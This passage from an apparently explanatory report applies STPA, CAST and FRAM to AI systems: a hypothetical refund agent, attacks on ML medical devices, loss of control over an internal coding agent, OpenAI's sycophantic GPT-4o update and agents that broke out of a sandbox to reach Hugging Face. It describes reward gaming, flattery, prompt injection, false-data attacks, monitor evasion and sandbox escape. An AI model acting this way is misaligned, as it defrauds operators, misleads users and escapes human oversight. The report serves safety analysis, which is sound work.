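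A defender could answer that the method is meant for deciding strategy, meaning what to protect and where control is weak, before anyone studies particular attacks. Yu and colleagues agree that its creators intended it for high-level decisions. The defender could add that analysts can list a breach of confidentiality as a loss. The retailer did so with L-3, yet its table of control actions still left out the replies through which the agent could expose customers' data. The objection about confidentiality still holds, because listing the loss doesn't help much if the diagram omits the route by which the data gets out.

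Some repairs explicitly add the attacker back into the analysis. *A formal methodology, based on STPA and leveraging Event-B* combines a modified STPA with a model of the adversary for use on critical infrastructure. Event-B is a mathematical language for specifying a system and proving properties of it. Other repairs keep the order of the analysis but change the diagram.

### Mapping the diagram onto real equipment

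*STPA-SafeSec* (Friedberg, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2017) combines STPA and STPA-Sec in one procedure. It adds security constraints to the safety constraints, so the analysis can include security problems that don't threaten anyone's safety. It also maps the abstract control structure onto the real components that implement it. The test case comes from the power grid, where a single arrow on a diagram can represent a lot of equipment.

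Suppose a town's generator has been running separately from the main grid. Before a controller reconnects them, their alternating voltages have to be in step, or the surge may damage the generator. On the control diagram, one arrow represents the measurement of how far out of step they are. That measurement may depend on two measuring devices, a network and synchronized clocks. At 50 cycles per second, one cycle lasts 20 milliseconds, so an attacker who shifts one clock by 5 milliseconds makes the measurement wrong by a quarter of a cycle without touching the generator, the grid or the controller. An analyst who looked only at the arrow could write "false feedback", but would have no reason to consider the clocks.

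In the refund agent's diagram, the arrow for order records might represent a warehouse scanner, a courier feed, a database, and a program that copies part of each record into the agent's input. The team can then write a security constraint for each component, such as that only the warehouse scanner may set a return date. To write that constraint, the team needs a list of everyone and everything that can currently change the date, which the retailer may never have compiled.

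### Following the data

Yu and colleagues change the diagram more thoroughly in STPA-DFSec, which replaces the control structure with a map of data flows. The basic unit is a function, such as encryption or data transmission, that processes inputs and passes on the result. The first step also gives analysts more prompts than STPA-Sec does. It provides a general list of losses (life or injury, physical property, non-physical property such as reputation, and the environment) and has analysts link each vulnerability to confidentiality, integrity or availability.

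The third step is to consider whether each function could cause a vulnerability by not running, or by running under the wrong conditions or at the wrong time. The fourth is to look for causes in the function itself, its inputs, the way other parts call it, the computing resources it needs and the links it uses.

The researchers used both methods to analyse a digital car key, which consists of a smartphone, a cloud server and a controller in the car door. They found that every STPA-Sec scenario had a counterpart in the data-flow analysis, which also produced scenarios that STPA-Sec had missed. In one of these, an attacker keeps a component's processor so busy that data arrives too late. The data-flow analysis showed where a problem arose, but one of its scenarios often corresponded to several STPA-Sec scenarios, because the same transmission function serves many commands. STPA-Sec was better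 at connecting a problem with the situation in which a driver would encounter it.

The comparison is suggestive at best, because the same people carried out both analyses and had designed one of the methods. Yu and colleagues argue that using the same analysts makes the results comparable, but admit that it may have affected their validity. They planned to repeat the work with separate groups.

For the refund agent, following the data does fill a gap in the analysis. A customer's address goes from the order database into the agent's input and may appear in a reply, so the team has to examine the function that writes replies. The address also goes into the week's training tickets. If the next version of the agent memorises it, a different customer might be able to extract it months later. The retailer's original table has no command that corresponds to this path.

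In *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026) instead combine safety and security using attack-fault trees, which add the steps of attacks to a fault tree. In their example, the event at the top of the tree is a drone crashing into a person. The drone can leave its course if its control messages are lost, either because the connection is poor or because an attacker floods the receiver with traffic. Their software estimates how likely an attack is using a public score for the chance that somebody will exploit a known flaw.

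Pekaric and colleagues leave out profiles of particular attackers because experts would have to write them by hand, and an inaccurate profile could create a false sense of security. Young and Leveson would presumably approve of this choice. But the tree also brings back failure probabilities, which suit software badly. For example, there is no published score for the chance that a week's training has taught a refund agent to overpay. The tree also covers confidentiality only where a breach could make the system fail, so it would omit an address sent to the wrong customer.

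### Attacks on medical devices that learn

The most detailed uses of STPA-Sec on machine learning covered here concern medical devices. In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) concentrate on false data injection, in which an attacker feeds false measurements to a trained model. They examined 15 devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and judged 11 susceptible, with possible consequences ranging from loss of sight to death. A device that reads scans or blood sugar usually depends on cameras, meters, phones and networks from other companies. A flaw in any of these may be enough for an attack, so the attacker often doesn't need to break into the device itself.

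Mitra and colleagues also collected more than 1,460 reports of adverse events from 2015 to 2024. About 92% concerned malfunctions and 7.8% injuries. Roughly 61% of the reported problems involved poor or inaccurate inputs and readings, or results that missed a condition the patient had. The reports are useful for a security analysis, even though they don't show that anyone attacked the devices, because a false reading can harm a patient in the same way whether a dirty lens or an intruder caused it. The researchers use language models to help extract causes from such reports in the manner of CAST, then apply STPA-Sec to work out how someone could cause similar harm on purpose.

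Their main example is d-Nav, an app that recommends insulin doses. The hazard is dangerously low blood sugar, and the unsafe control action is an excessive dose. They gave a language model the system's description, its data flows and a known flaw in a Wi-Fi router, and it produced a nine-step attack. In the first six steps, the attacker gets into the patient's network through the router, intercepts the glucose readings and calculates which false reading would mislead the app's model. The last three trace the effect of the false reading through the app's model and the dose calculator to the patient. This description is more specific than "false feedback", and a manufacturer could act on it, for example by authenticating each reading.

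*SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) automates much of this work. The tool takes a device's control structure and documents, identifies the technologies in them, and searches a public register for recent flaws in those technologies. A language model selects the flaws that could let an attacker inject false data. Another prompt then produces an attack in five stages: reconnaissance, gaining access, gaining higher privileges, carrying out the attack, and impact on the patient.

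The researchers tried the tool on five FDA-cleared devices, including ones that recommend insulin doses, measure bone density and grade embryos. It found all 30 technologies named in the documents and retrieved 165 known flaws. It selected 57 of these as relevant, and the researchers confirmed 36 by hand, a precision of 63.2%. They also checked a random 22 of the 108 flaws the tool had rejected and found none that it should have kept. But the sample was small, and if six of the 108 had been relevant, a random 22 would have missed all six about a quarter of the time.

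Hallajiyan and colleagues report that 95.3% of the attack scenarios were accurate. This is the average of the scores for five devices. Four scored 100%, and the fifth, a system that looks for eye disease in diabetics, scored 76.5%. But the fifth device accounted for 17 of the 36 scenarios. Counting each scenario equally gives 32 correct, or about 89%. Two language models judged the scenarios, and both had to agree that every step was correct. People had checked the attack steps in only one scenario per device, when the researchers were choosing which model to use.

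The tool's clearest advantage is speed: it took about three minutes on the eye-disease system, and the researchers estimate that an analyst would have needed five and a half hours. They still recommend a final human review. For one kind of attack, SAMD addresses the complaint about guidance, because analysts no longer have to remember every flaw in every router. But it searches a register of known flaws, and one reason to start from vulnerable states was that they cover attacks nobody has recorded yet.

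### One undue refund, three causes

The refund team can check its constraints against three causes of the same undue refund: a learned objective that favours closed tickets, a hidden instruction, and a manipulated closing signal.

| Constraint | Learned objective | Hidden instruction | Manipulated signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment software must pay only refunds that the order record supports | Blocks the refund | Blocks the refund | Blocks the refund |
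| The reward must deduct a point for every refund that the order record does not support | Removes the incentive | Does little against a new trick | Removes the incentive |
| The agent must not receive text that the customer cannot see | No effect | Blocks the refund | No effect |
| Training must exclude tickets from groups of linked accounts | No effect | No effect | Weakens the attack |

The payment check works whatever the cause because it acts on the command that reaches the payment software. *SAFE and Secure* describes a hazard analysis, SAFE, that combines an adversary model with older categories of faults so that analysts can describe an error's immediate effect on a component separately from its cause. For the payment software, that effect is an order to pay money that isn't due.

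The change to the reward addresses two causes, only one of which involves an attacker. Even if the group reopens every refused ticket, an undue refund now has an average reward of −0.025, compared with 0.30 for a refusal. Refusing is still better because the group can control when its own tickets stay closed but can't alter the order record. The change helps less against hidden instructions, since an attacker can write one unlike anything in the training tickets.

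The last two constraints in the table work only against attackers, but they are still worth having. The payment check may let a refund through if the order record is wrong or out of date, and the agent has one less reason to request that refund if the message contains no hidden text.

The payment check is also less dependable against an attacker, who can look for its weak point, while a fault in the agent would hit it only by chance. A customer who hears about the check may send back an empty box and rely on the courier to mark it "returned". To protect the safety constraint, the retailer needs a security constraint that an order record must not show a return until warehouse staff have looked inside the parcel.

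### When protecting the money delays the customer

Safety and security requirements can support each other, conflict, or be unrelated. A door that unlocks when the power fails lets people escape from a fire but also lets thieves in. In *Rapid Integration of CPS Security and Safety*, Asplund, McDermid and colleagues (2018) observe that safety and security often influence each other in systems that combine computers with physical equipment, and that preventing bad effects may take a large and rigorous effort.

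Suppose the retailer's security team decides to hold every refund claim whose message contains hidden text until a person has checked it. Honest customers will trigger the rule too, because some email programs add invisible text to messages. Say the rule holds ten valid claims a day and the staff can check eight, in order of arrival. The queue grows by two claims a day. After 56 days it contains 112 claims, so a new one waits 14 days. From then on, the rule causes the retailer to violate SC-2, which requires it to pay every valid claim within 14 days.

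An attacker could also exploit the rule by sending 14 worthless claims with hidden text every day. The queue would then grow by 16 a day and reach 112 in a week. The attacker would get no money, but customers with valid claims would not be paid.

Two separate teams might each think their part had succeeded. The security team would see that no claim with a hidden instruction is paid without a check, and the customer-service team would see a staffing problem. A joint analysis lists "hold claim" in the table of control actions as an action that can be dangerous both when it is missing [H-1] and when it lasts too long [H-2].

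The retailer can ease the conflict by paying a held claim at once if the order record supports it. If that releases nine of the ten valid claims each day, the staff can easily handle the one that is left. But under the same attack, 15 claims a day would still reach them. The queue would grow by seven claims a day and reach 112 after 16 days instead of seven days. To protect SC-2 during such an attack, the retailer would have to hire more staff or find a fair way to move some customers up the queue.

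### The model among the people who can change a record

For learned objectives, most of the benefit of STPA-Sec comes from the parts it shares with STPA. The unsafe control action already covered the undue refund before the team considered any attacker. The security step adds attackers, who act on purpose, and a model that has only learned from a bad reward does not obviously count as one.

The published applications narrow the analysis further. Yu and colleagues assume that the car key works properly unless somebody interferes with it, and they exclude errors in its development. Mitra and colleagues mention DeepSTPA, the extension that covers training, but exclude failures in model development. SAMD covers only false data that reaches a finished model. Each choice is reasonable for a security study, but together they leave out development, where a wrong objective would form.

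Mitra and colleagues list reinforcement learning as the technique behind d-Nav. Rismani and colleagues carried out an ordinary STPA of an insulin pump that also used reinforcement learning, and included a badly designed reward among the causes of a wrong dose. Both studies considered a patient who receives too much insulin. But a manufacturer that worked only from the d-Nav attack would secure the router and the connection to the glucose meter, and would have no reason to examine the reward.

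In the fourth step, a team can also treat the model as an insider and look for ways it could get an undue refund past the payment check. This assumption has the same strengths and weaknesses in STPA as elsewhere.

STPA-SafeSec's component mapping helps even if analysts don't suspect the model. A security analyst who wants to keep thieves from abusing the exception for faulty goods has to list everyone who can mark an item as faulty, and that list will include the refund agent. If the retailer then allows only the warehouse to mark items as faulty, neither a thief with a stolen staff password nor the agent can use the exception to trigger an undue refund. The retailer would still have to examine the reward to learn why the agent kept trying.

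## Turning scenarios into safety constraints and checking that they hold

For each of its loss scenarios, the refund team still has to decide what must be true instead, how to test for it, how to watch it in service and who will answer for it. The first part is nearly mechanical, because the team can reverse each unsafe control action into a constraint on the controller. Thomas (2020) gives a template for each of the four types:

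| Unsafe when the command is | Template | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The controller must give the command in this context | The refund agent must issue a refund when the claim is valid |
| Present | The controller must not give the command in this context | The refund agent must not issue a refund that is not due |
| Mistimed | The controller must give the command within a set time of an event | The operations team must suspend the agent within a day of the start of a run of undue refunds |
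| Of the wrong duration | The controller must stop the command within a set time of an event | The operations team must end a suspension within a day of the release of a corrected version |

A command can also end too soon. Leveson and Thomas require that an aircraft's automatic brake stay on until the plane has slowed to taxiing speed, and the retailer can likewise require that nobody end a suspension until the training team has corrected the agent.

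Reversing a command gives a controller a duty, but not always the means to carry it out. The operations team can't suspend the agent within a day if it takes a week to learn of the undue refunds. The loss scenario records that the team left the agent running because its only feedback was total refunds and closed tickets. So the retailer needs a second constraint, that the operations team must receive a daily estimate of how many refunds were undue.

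Constraints on the agent are harder to enforce because nobody writes the agent's decision rule directly. The retailer can put "You must not issue a refund that is not due" in the agent's instructions, or build it into the reward, and still not know whether the trained model will follow it. The retailer therefore has to enforce the constraint in the payment software or at the release decision, and use its wording as a standard for testing the agent.

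For three of its scenarios, the team might write:

| Loss scenario | Constraint | Test before release | Monitor in service | Owner | Traces to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training team releases a version that pays undue claims, because it has the best closing rate | The training team must not release a version that pays undue test claims | 200 undue claims of many kinds, some from customers who vow to keep writing | Random audit of paid refunds | Head of training | H-1, L-1 |
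| The operations team leaves the agent running, because its feedback does not show undue refunds | The operations team must suspend the agent within a day of the start of a run of undue refunds | A drill with staged refunds, timed from the first payment to the suspension | Daily refund rate | Operations manager on duty | H-1, L-1 |
| A reply discourages a customer with a valid claim, and the closed ticket counts as a success | The agent must not send replies that discourage valid claims | Scripted customers with valid claims who give up when discouraged | Calls to a random sample of customers who stopped writing | Head of customer service | H-2, L-2 |

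The tests come directly from the scenarios, which is one of the uses Leveson and Thomas suggest for them. But even a perfect result doesn't rule out failures. A version of the agent that pays 1.5% of undue claims would still refuse all 200 in the test about one time in 20, and the result applies only to claims like those tested. The monitors are meant to catch failures that the tests miss.

If the retailer wants to raise the refund limit from $100 to $200, it can use the last column to look up every constraint and monitor that depends on the limit. It can also use the column to look for losses that no row covers. None of the three rows traces to L-3, the exposure of customers' data, so the team has more rows to write.

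In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues write three constraints for each hazard: one to prevent it, one to detect and correct it, and one to recover after a loss. For undue refunds, the retailer already has the first two in SC-1 and SC-4. The third might require the training team, after a run of undue refunds, to find the tickets involved and remove them from the training data. Because those tickets closed and stayed closed, they would otherwise teach the next version to give undue refunds too.

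### How long an undue refund stays hidden

SC-4 requires the retailer to find out about an undue refund within a day. Take a version of the agent that pays 70 proper refunds a day and 30 undue ones of $100 each, which costs the retailer $3,000 a day. An auditor checks 1% of all refunds, chosen at random, and recognises 60% of the undue ones that come up. The expected number of catches a day is

30 × 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.18.

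The first catch therefore takes about 1 / 0.18 = 5.6 days on average, by which time the retailer has lost about $16,700. If it instead checked the refund rate every day and noticed the rise from 70 refunds to 100, it would lose about $3,000.

The time until the audit first catches something varies widely around the average. The audit has only about a one in six chance of catching anything on the first day, and a one in 20 chance of catching nothing for more than 16 days, by which time the loss is about $50,000.

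The retailer's average loss before the first discovery is the same even if the agent pays undue refunds more slowly. Each undue refund has a 0.6% chance of discovery, so the first discovery comes on average with the 167th. If the agent paid only three undue refunds a day, the retailer would still lose about $16,700 on average, spread over eight weeks. To bring the average loss down to $3,000 with the audit alone, the auditor would have to check 5.6% of refunds, or five or six a day instead of one. At five minutes each, that would take less than half an hour a day.

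The calculation assumes that the auditor draws the sample at random, that the agent's behaviour does not depend on the checks, and that the auditor is equally likely to recognise every kind of undue refund. If the 40% that the auditor misses are all refunds for goods wrongly marked as faulty, and the agent pays only undue refunds of that kind, the audit will never catch one. The calculation also assumes that the auditor checks the sample the same day and that the operations team suspends the agent after a single catch. If the team dismissed the first catch as a fluke and waited for a second, the average loss would be about $33,300.

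The $3,000 figure also depends on assumptions. The number of proper refunds will vary around 70 a day. If they arrive independently, an alarm set at 90 will go off by chance about once in 12 weeks, and it will detect the rise to 100 on the first day about 85% of the time. A batch of faulty headphones would also set it off, so someone has to investigate each alarm before blaming the agent.

More seriously, the check works only if the undue refunds appear suddenly and add to the usual total. If the new version also talks 30 customers a day out of valid claims, the total stays at 70 and the alarm doesn't go off, even though the retailer suffers both losses. Training may also increase undue refunds gradually, with the daily number rising by just two each week. An alarm that compares each day with the week before won't detect the rise from 70 refunds a day to 100, which takes 15 weeks and costs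 $168,000. A fixed threshold would trigger the alarm sooner, but only as long as 70 remains the right baseline.

### Assumptions that expire

Leveson and Thomas check controls by checking assumptions like that one. They define a leading indicator as a warning sign that an assumption behind a control has broken, has become dangerously weak or is changing. Leveson uses STAMP to find these signs, so they come from the design of the particular system rather than a general list.

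TCAS, a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them how to avoid a collision, shows how an assumption can become false over time. Its designers assumed that there would be at most 24 aircraft within five nautical miles for 20 years from 1990. Many of the system's calculations depend on this figure. If traffic exceeded that density, TCAS could become unsafe without anyone changing it or any part wearing out.

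People often fail to notice such a change even when the evidence is dramatic. In the 1970s, engineers judged a chemical catalyst to be inert, so they ruled it out as a cause of accidents. Over the years its composition and manufacture changed, and it contributed to explosions at two plants owned by the same company. The company's engineers still treated the catalyst as inert when they designed another plant, which later had a serious accident.

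In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. The designers of the air traffic system had assumed that two controllers would be on duty, and that airlines would train pilots to obey TCAS if it contradicted the controller on the ground. But the control centre had been working with one controller at night for some time, and the airline had long since stopped meeting the assumption about training. Apparently nobody had the job of checking, or whoever had it wasn't doing it. If someone had been checking, the failure of either assumption could have served as a warning before the collision. This is why the retailer's table has an "owner" column, which should also give a person's name beside each role.

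Leveson and Thomas distinguish between shaping actions, which keep an assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. The retailer's payment check is a shaping action because it stops undue refunds. The $5,000 daily limit is a hedging action that reduces the damage if the payment check fails. Some assumptions can fail only after a particular change, so the retailer can wait for that change before checking them again. Leveson and Thomas call these changes signposts. For the refund agent, they would include a new refund policy, a holiday sale and every new release.

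For each indicator, the retailer should record the assumption, how and when someone will check it, and what they will do if it is false. The entry for the alarm might read:

- **Assumption:** the agent pays about 70 proper refunds a day.
- **How:** the auditor estimates the number from a random sample of paid refunds.
- **When:** on the first of each month, and after any signpost.
- **Action:** reset the alarm, and double the audit until that is done.

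The retailer should write down the action in advance because people tend to explain away bad news when it conflicts with their other goals. For the same reason, Leveson and Thomas suggest that an independent group may have to do the checking. The finance department would be a better choice than the operations team, which judges its success mainly by closed tickets.

Thomas and Malmquist (2018) apply a similar scheme to pilots. One danger is that a pilot raises the nose of an aircraft that is already flying too slowly. Airlines rely on training to prevent this, and assume that a trained pilot will recognise the low speed. Signs that this assumption is failing include stall warnings and cases in which a pilot raises the nose without enough thrust. Airlines can look for both in flights that land safely, so they can find out that the training isn't working before a crash.

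New controls introduce new assumptions. TCAS instructions to climb or descend could distract pilots during takeoff, so the designers let pilots switch them off. The designers then had to assume that pilots would do so only during takeoff and certain landings. Similarly, if the retailer lets staff silence the refund alarm during a sale, it must check that they turn it back on.

A large system may have many such assumptions. Leveson and Thomas recommend dealing with as many as possible in the design and using signposts to limit how much checking the rest need. They advise against ranking assumptions by how likely each is to fail, because people are bad at estimating the probability of future events. A company with limited staff will still have to use judgement to decide what to check first.

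### A coding agent inside an AI company

Carlucci and colleagues looked for weak controls in a case with higher stakes than refunds, an AI coding agent that a company uses internally. The company gives the agent access to its code and infrastructure, and possibly to the systems that train and test its models. The researchers define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

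The company is a composite, reconstructed from published safety frameworks, reports on models and their monitoring, and laws. It is assumed to have a reasonable set of safeguards, including access controls, automated monitoring and human review of code. Three methods were then applied to find out what could still go wrong.

The first was STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), which Fleming developed in a 2015 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts use it to check a plan before anyone builds the system. They start with a document that describes who will control what and what feedback each controller will get. They then check whether each control loop is complete, whether the plan assigns every responsibility for safety, and whether the controllers coordinate with one another. AI companies don't publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one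 from the companies' other publications and from current law.

Their model had 21 rows, one for each control relationship. Where they couldn't tell from the sources who governs a safeguard, they recorded a gap instead of guessing. In a second pass, they checked their derived requirements against outside research and disclosures and marked each one supported, violated or unknown. They treated each unknown as something companies would have to disclose before an outsider could check it.

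The first pass produced about 50 items. The sources described monitoring and enforcement in some detail but had much less on who sets the policies behind them. Four control actions had no named controller, including reporting incidents to the regulator and pausing or restricting a model if confidence in it drops. Another four mechanisms, such as access control, enforced rules with no named author or maintainer. Reviewers might therefore approve many small changes that are each reasonable, while nobody tracks their combined effect.

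The third pattern was an imbalance of authority. A named safety officer can allow temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but the researchers found nobody in their sources with a matching power to withdraw it. Their own table weakens this finding slightly, because the same officer may restrict deployment as part of decisions about scaling. The gap is clearer for a model already in use.

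As Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge, a control missing from public documents may still exist inside the company. For example, someone may have the power to pause a model even though the company hasn't said so. But a regulator that cannot find out who has this power cannot check that it works. The retailer did have an internal gap, since nobody there selected the training tickets.

Their second method was STPA. They listed six losses, including loss of intellectual property and loss of human control over the company's code, and eight hazards. The three controllers in the control structure were the safety and security staff, a software engineer and the agent. They used language models to draft about 250 loss scenarios and group them into 35 general types. One type is feedback that measures a proxy for what matters, which describes the retailer's closed tickets well.

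The unsafe control action that they single out is a command to stop the agent that comes after it has already produced harmful output. The decision is right and the command works, but it is late, either because the approval procedure takes too long or because the warning was delayed or lost on its way to the staff. In the composite company, people review a flagged session about 30 minutes after it ends, while some of the agent's tasks last for hours or a whole day. The constraint is a comparison of times:

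*time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is done.*

A company that cannot shorten the left side can lengthen the right side instead. Carlucci and colleagues propose slowing the agent down or holding its output until the overseers have caught up. The retailer could hold every refund for 24 hours before paying it. If the daily check showed the rise from 70 refunds to 100, the first day's undue refunds would still be unpaid, and the $3,000 loss would fall to almost nothing. Customers would wait one more day, well within the 14 days that SC-2 allows.

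### How ordinary work wears controls down

Analysts use STECA and STPA to examine a control structure as designed. Carlucci and colleagues chose their third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), to examine what happens to a good structure in everyday use. In FRAM, which Hollnagel set out in a 2012 book, the analyst divides the work into functions and describes each by up to six aspects: its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and time limits. If the output of one function is an input or control of another, variation in the first can affect the second. Many small variations, each acceptable on its own, can then combine to cause an accident even though nothing has failed.

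The researchers modelled six functions: using the agent to develop software, writing the code, adding it to the company's codebase, monitoring the agent, providing the computing infrastructure, and setting policies. They found four patterns.

They call the first "correlated control drift". The policies shape the other controls at once, and the people who maintain them are under the same pressures everywhere, such as the need to ship products and weariness with false alarms. Exceptions accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and review requirements stay the same while the amount of code grows. Each adjustment makes sense locally, but they all loosen control.

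Suppose three independent checks each miss one undue refund in ten, so that together they miss one in 1,000. If each check gets worse during a busy season and misses three in ten, together they miss 27 in 1,000. Each manager sees one check's miss rate triple, but the miss rate of the whole system has risen 27-fold. If all three checks came to miss the same kind of refund, up to 300 in 1,000 could get through.

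The second pattern comes from replacing the model. A company may install a more capable model overnight while its monitoring and review remain set for the old one. Carlucci and colleagues treat this as an occasional event, but the retailer replaces its model every week, so it would have to confirm each time that its tests, audit and alarm suit the new version. People tend to stop doing a weekly check carefully if it always passes.

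In the third, the agent's own work gradually becomes the standard by which people judge it. Its code, tests and documentation go into the shared codebase and shape what reviewers regard as normal. Any consistent bias in the agent's work then becomes part of the checks that should reveal it. The same would happen at the retailer if auditors settled doubtful claims by looking up how the agent had decided similar ones.

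The fourth concerns human review. A reviewer who receives the agent's code with its explanation tends to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently. More time would not solve this, because even a careful reviewer reads the code with the explanation in mind. The retailer could have its auditors decide whether a refund was due, and only then show them the agent's reasons.

Because of these patterns, a regulator should ask for more than a published description of the controls, which can show that a control exists but not whether it still works. Carlucci and colleagues propose that companies regularly report operating figures, such as how much of the agent's activity they monitor, how long they take to act on an alert, how much code each reviewer handles, and how many exceptions are in force and for how long. They suggest publishing only summaries and giving the full data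 to an auditor in confidence, because some of the figures could help an attacker.

There is still little evidence that all this happens in AI companies. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only public descriptions of how the work is supposed to be done. They present their findings as candidates that a company with operational data would have to confirm, and note that other analysts might draw the system differently. They do not rank the hazards because they had no data on how often each occurs or how much harm it does. They did discard two further patterns that the method produced, one as unrealistic under the safeguards they had assumed and the other as ordinary software quality management.

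FRAM also assumes that variation comes from people and systems doing their best in imperfect conditions, and that no part of the system optimises against the controls. Carlucci and colleagues say that an agent that strategically adapted to avoid monitoring would violate this assumption. The refund agent can violate it without acting strategically, as it did when the retailer checked only refunds above $50. If staff drop a check because it has never caught anything, they also change what the next version of the agent will learn.

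## Analysing two real incidents both ways

The refund agent is an invented example with only the faults its inventor gave it, so it can illustrate the two approaches but can't really test them. Two OpenAI incidents come closer to a test, and only the second involved an attacker. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

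### The five steps of CAST

CAST rests on the same theory as STPA but starts from a loss that has already happened. Leveson's 2019 handbook sets out its five steps. *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025) applies them to a health system's programme of extra care for high-risk patients. Places were limited, so a model gave each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile joined automatically, and those above the 55th went on to further evaluation. Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same scores, which suggests that other Black patients who needed the care did not get it.

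1. **Assemble the basic information.** The analysts record the loss (injury or death), the hazard (the system did not enrol high-risk patients), the safety constraint that should have prevented it, and the events in order.
2. **Model the control structure.** Here it contains the engineers who trained the model, the administrators who approved it, the model itself, the doctors and the patients.
3. **Analyse each component's part in the loss.** For each controller, the analysts write down its responsibility, what it did and why. The engineers trained the model to predict the cost of insurance claims, as a stand-in for medical need. They had no better measure, knew little about the patients' circumstances, and got no feedback on how the model performed in use.
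4. **Identify flaws in the control structure as a whole.** Doctors and administrators knew things about their patients that could have improved the model, but did not know how it worked out the scores.
5. **Create an improvement programme.** Walsh and Schulker recommend predicting something closer to need, such as the number of active chronic conditions, and publishing the model's decisions without patients' names.

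The claims data misled the model for much the same reason that closed tickets misled the retailer. Some groups use medical services less than they need to, so their claims make them look healthier than they are. The doctors did not correct the error, because they trusted the model and had a similar bias. Walsh and Schulker therefore warn that having doctors make the decisions would help only if the doctors did not share the model's bias.

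An earlier comparison of patients had revealed the disparity, and Walsh and Schulker used CAST to work back from it. CAST did not discover the bad stand-in, but it showed how many people contributed to the disparity and what each of them lacked. Walsh and Schulker also reviewed 100 AI incidents and found seven recurring losses and 14 hazards, none of them specific to AI.

There seems to be no published CAST analysis of the Hugging Face break-in. The analyses of both OpenAI incidents below are original to this report and rely on what OpenAI and outside investigators have published.

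### The update that flattered users

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

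The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One was an extra reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

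Changes that are harmless separately can add up to a harmful one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' immediate approval scores them 0.6 and 0.95. If approval makes up 20% of the total reward, the honest reply gets 0.76 and the flattering one 0.59, so training favours honesty. Now suppose approval starts at 0% of the reward and three changes each add 20 percentage points. Each change would pass a test on its own, but together they raise approval's share to 60%. The honest reply then gets 0.68 and the flattering one 0.77, so training favours flattery.

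OpenAI had mixed evidence before the release. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not identify flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. No test in the release process measured flattery, even though OpenAI's published principles for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive reaction, and later called this the wrong decision.

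An adversary model fits this incident poorly. Everyone who clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down had a little control over the training data, which is the closest thing here to an attacker's capability, but they were giving their honest opinions. A defender who searched the ratings for coordinated manipulation could have found none and concluded that the reward was safe.

OpenAI's release process had much the same weakness. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user. The company also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health, but it used its tests for deception and similar misbehaviour more to track progress than to stop a release. Its procedure was therefore much looser for how a model might treat an ordinary user than for what an attacker might do with it.

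A CAST analysis would begin with the loss. OpenAI mentions risks to mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, but reports no specific injury. The hazard is that ChatGPT encourages a user in a harmful belief or plan. The controllers above the model include the people who set the reward and those who decided on the release, while the expert testers supplied feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer, found OpenAI's first account thin but compared the second to a good postmortem of a computer outage. The second account contains much of what CAST's third step requires.

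The people who added the ratings reasoned correctly that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The people who approved the release had to weigh favourable numbers against a few testers' impressions. Each decision looks defensible on its own, but both relied on similar feedback from users. The new reward counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The trial on users counted them too, along with users' preferences between pairs of answers and how they used the product. A model that had learned to please people immediately would do well on both, so the trial was not an independent check on the reward. The automated tests didn't depend on users' ratings, but they didn't cover flattery well enough to catch it. The only remaining check was the expert testers, whose doubts had no fixed weight in the decision.

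OpenAI writes only that "we" decided to launch. An outsider can't tell who had the authority, or whether that person was also responsible for the product's popularity, so this part of the analysis is incomplete.

| | Adversary model | CAST |
|---|---|---|
| What it identifies | Ratings are a way to influence training | The reward and the user trial both relied on immediate approval; no release test measured flattery; testers' doubts had no fixed weight |
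| What it misses | Honest ratings can do the damage | How much each change contributed, and exactly what the model learned |
| Measures that follow | Look for manipulated ratings and limit any group's influence | Rebalance the reward; test the combined update for flattery; let testers' doubts hold up a release; follow users for longer |
| What OpenAI announced | Nothing aimed at manipulated ratings | Tests for flattery; power to block a launch over behaviour; more weight for expert testing; an optional early trial |

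The improvements listed in OpenAI's second account cover testing, release and communication. They match the CAST column except that none of them changes the reward. OpenAI may also have changed the reward, but better tests at release do not alone stop training from producing another unwanted behaviour. The goblins appeared with GPT-5.1, after OpenAI had announced these measures, and they too came from a reward for a style that people were meant to enjoy.

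### What the agents at Hugging Face were after

ExploitGym tests whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in July 2026 without the safeguards its products have, to measure the most the models could do. The agents had to work alone in a sandbox with no direct internet access. But they all obtained software packages through the same service, which they turned into a message board and a route to the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems.

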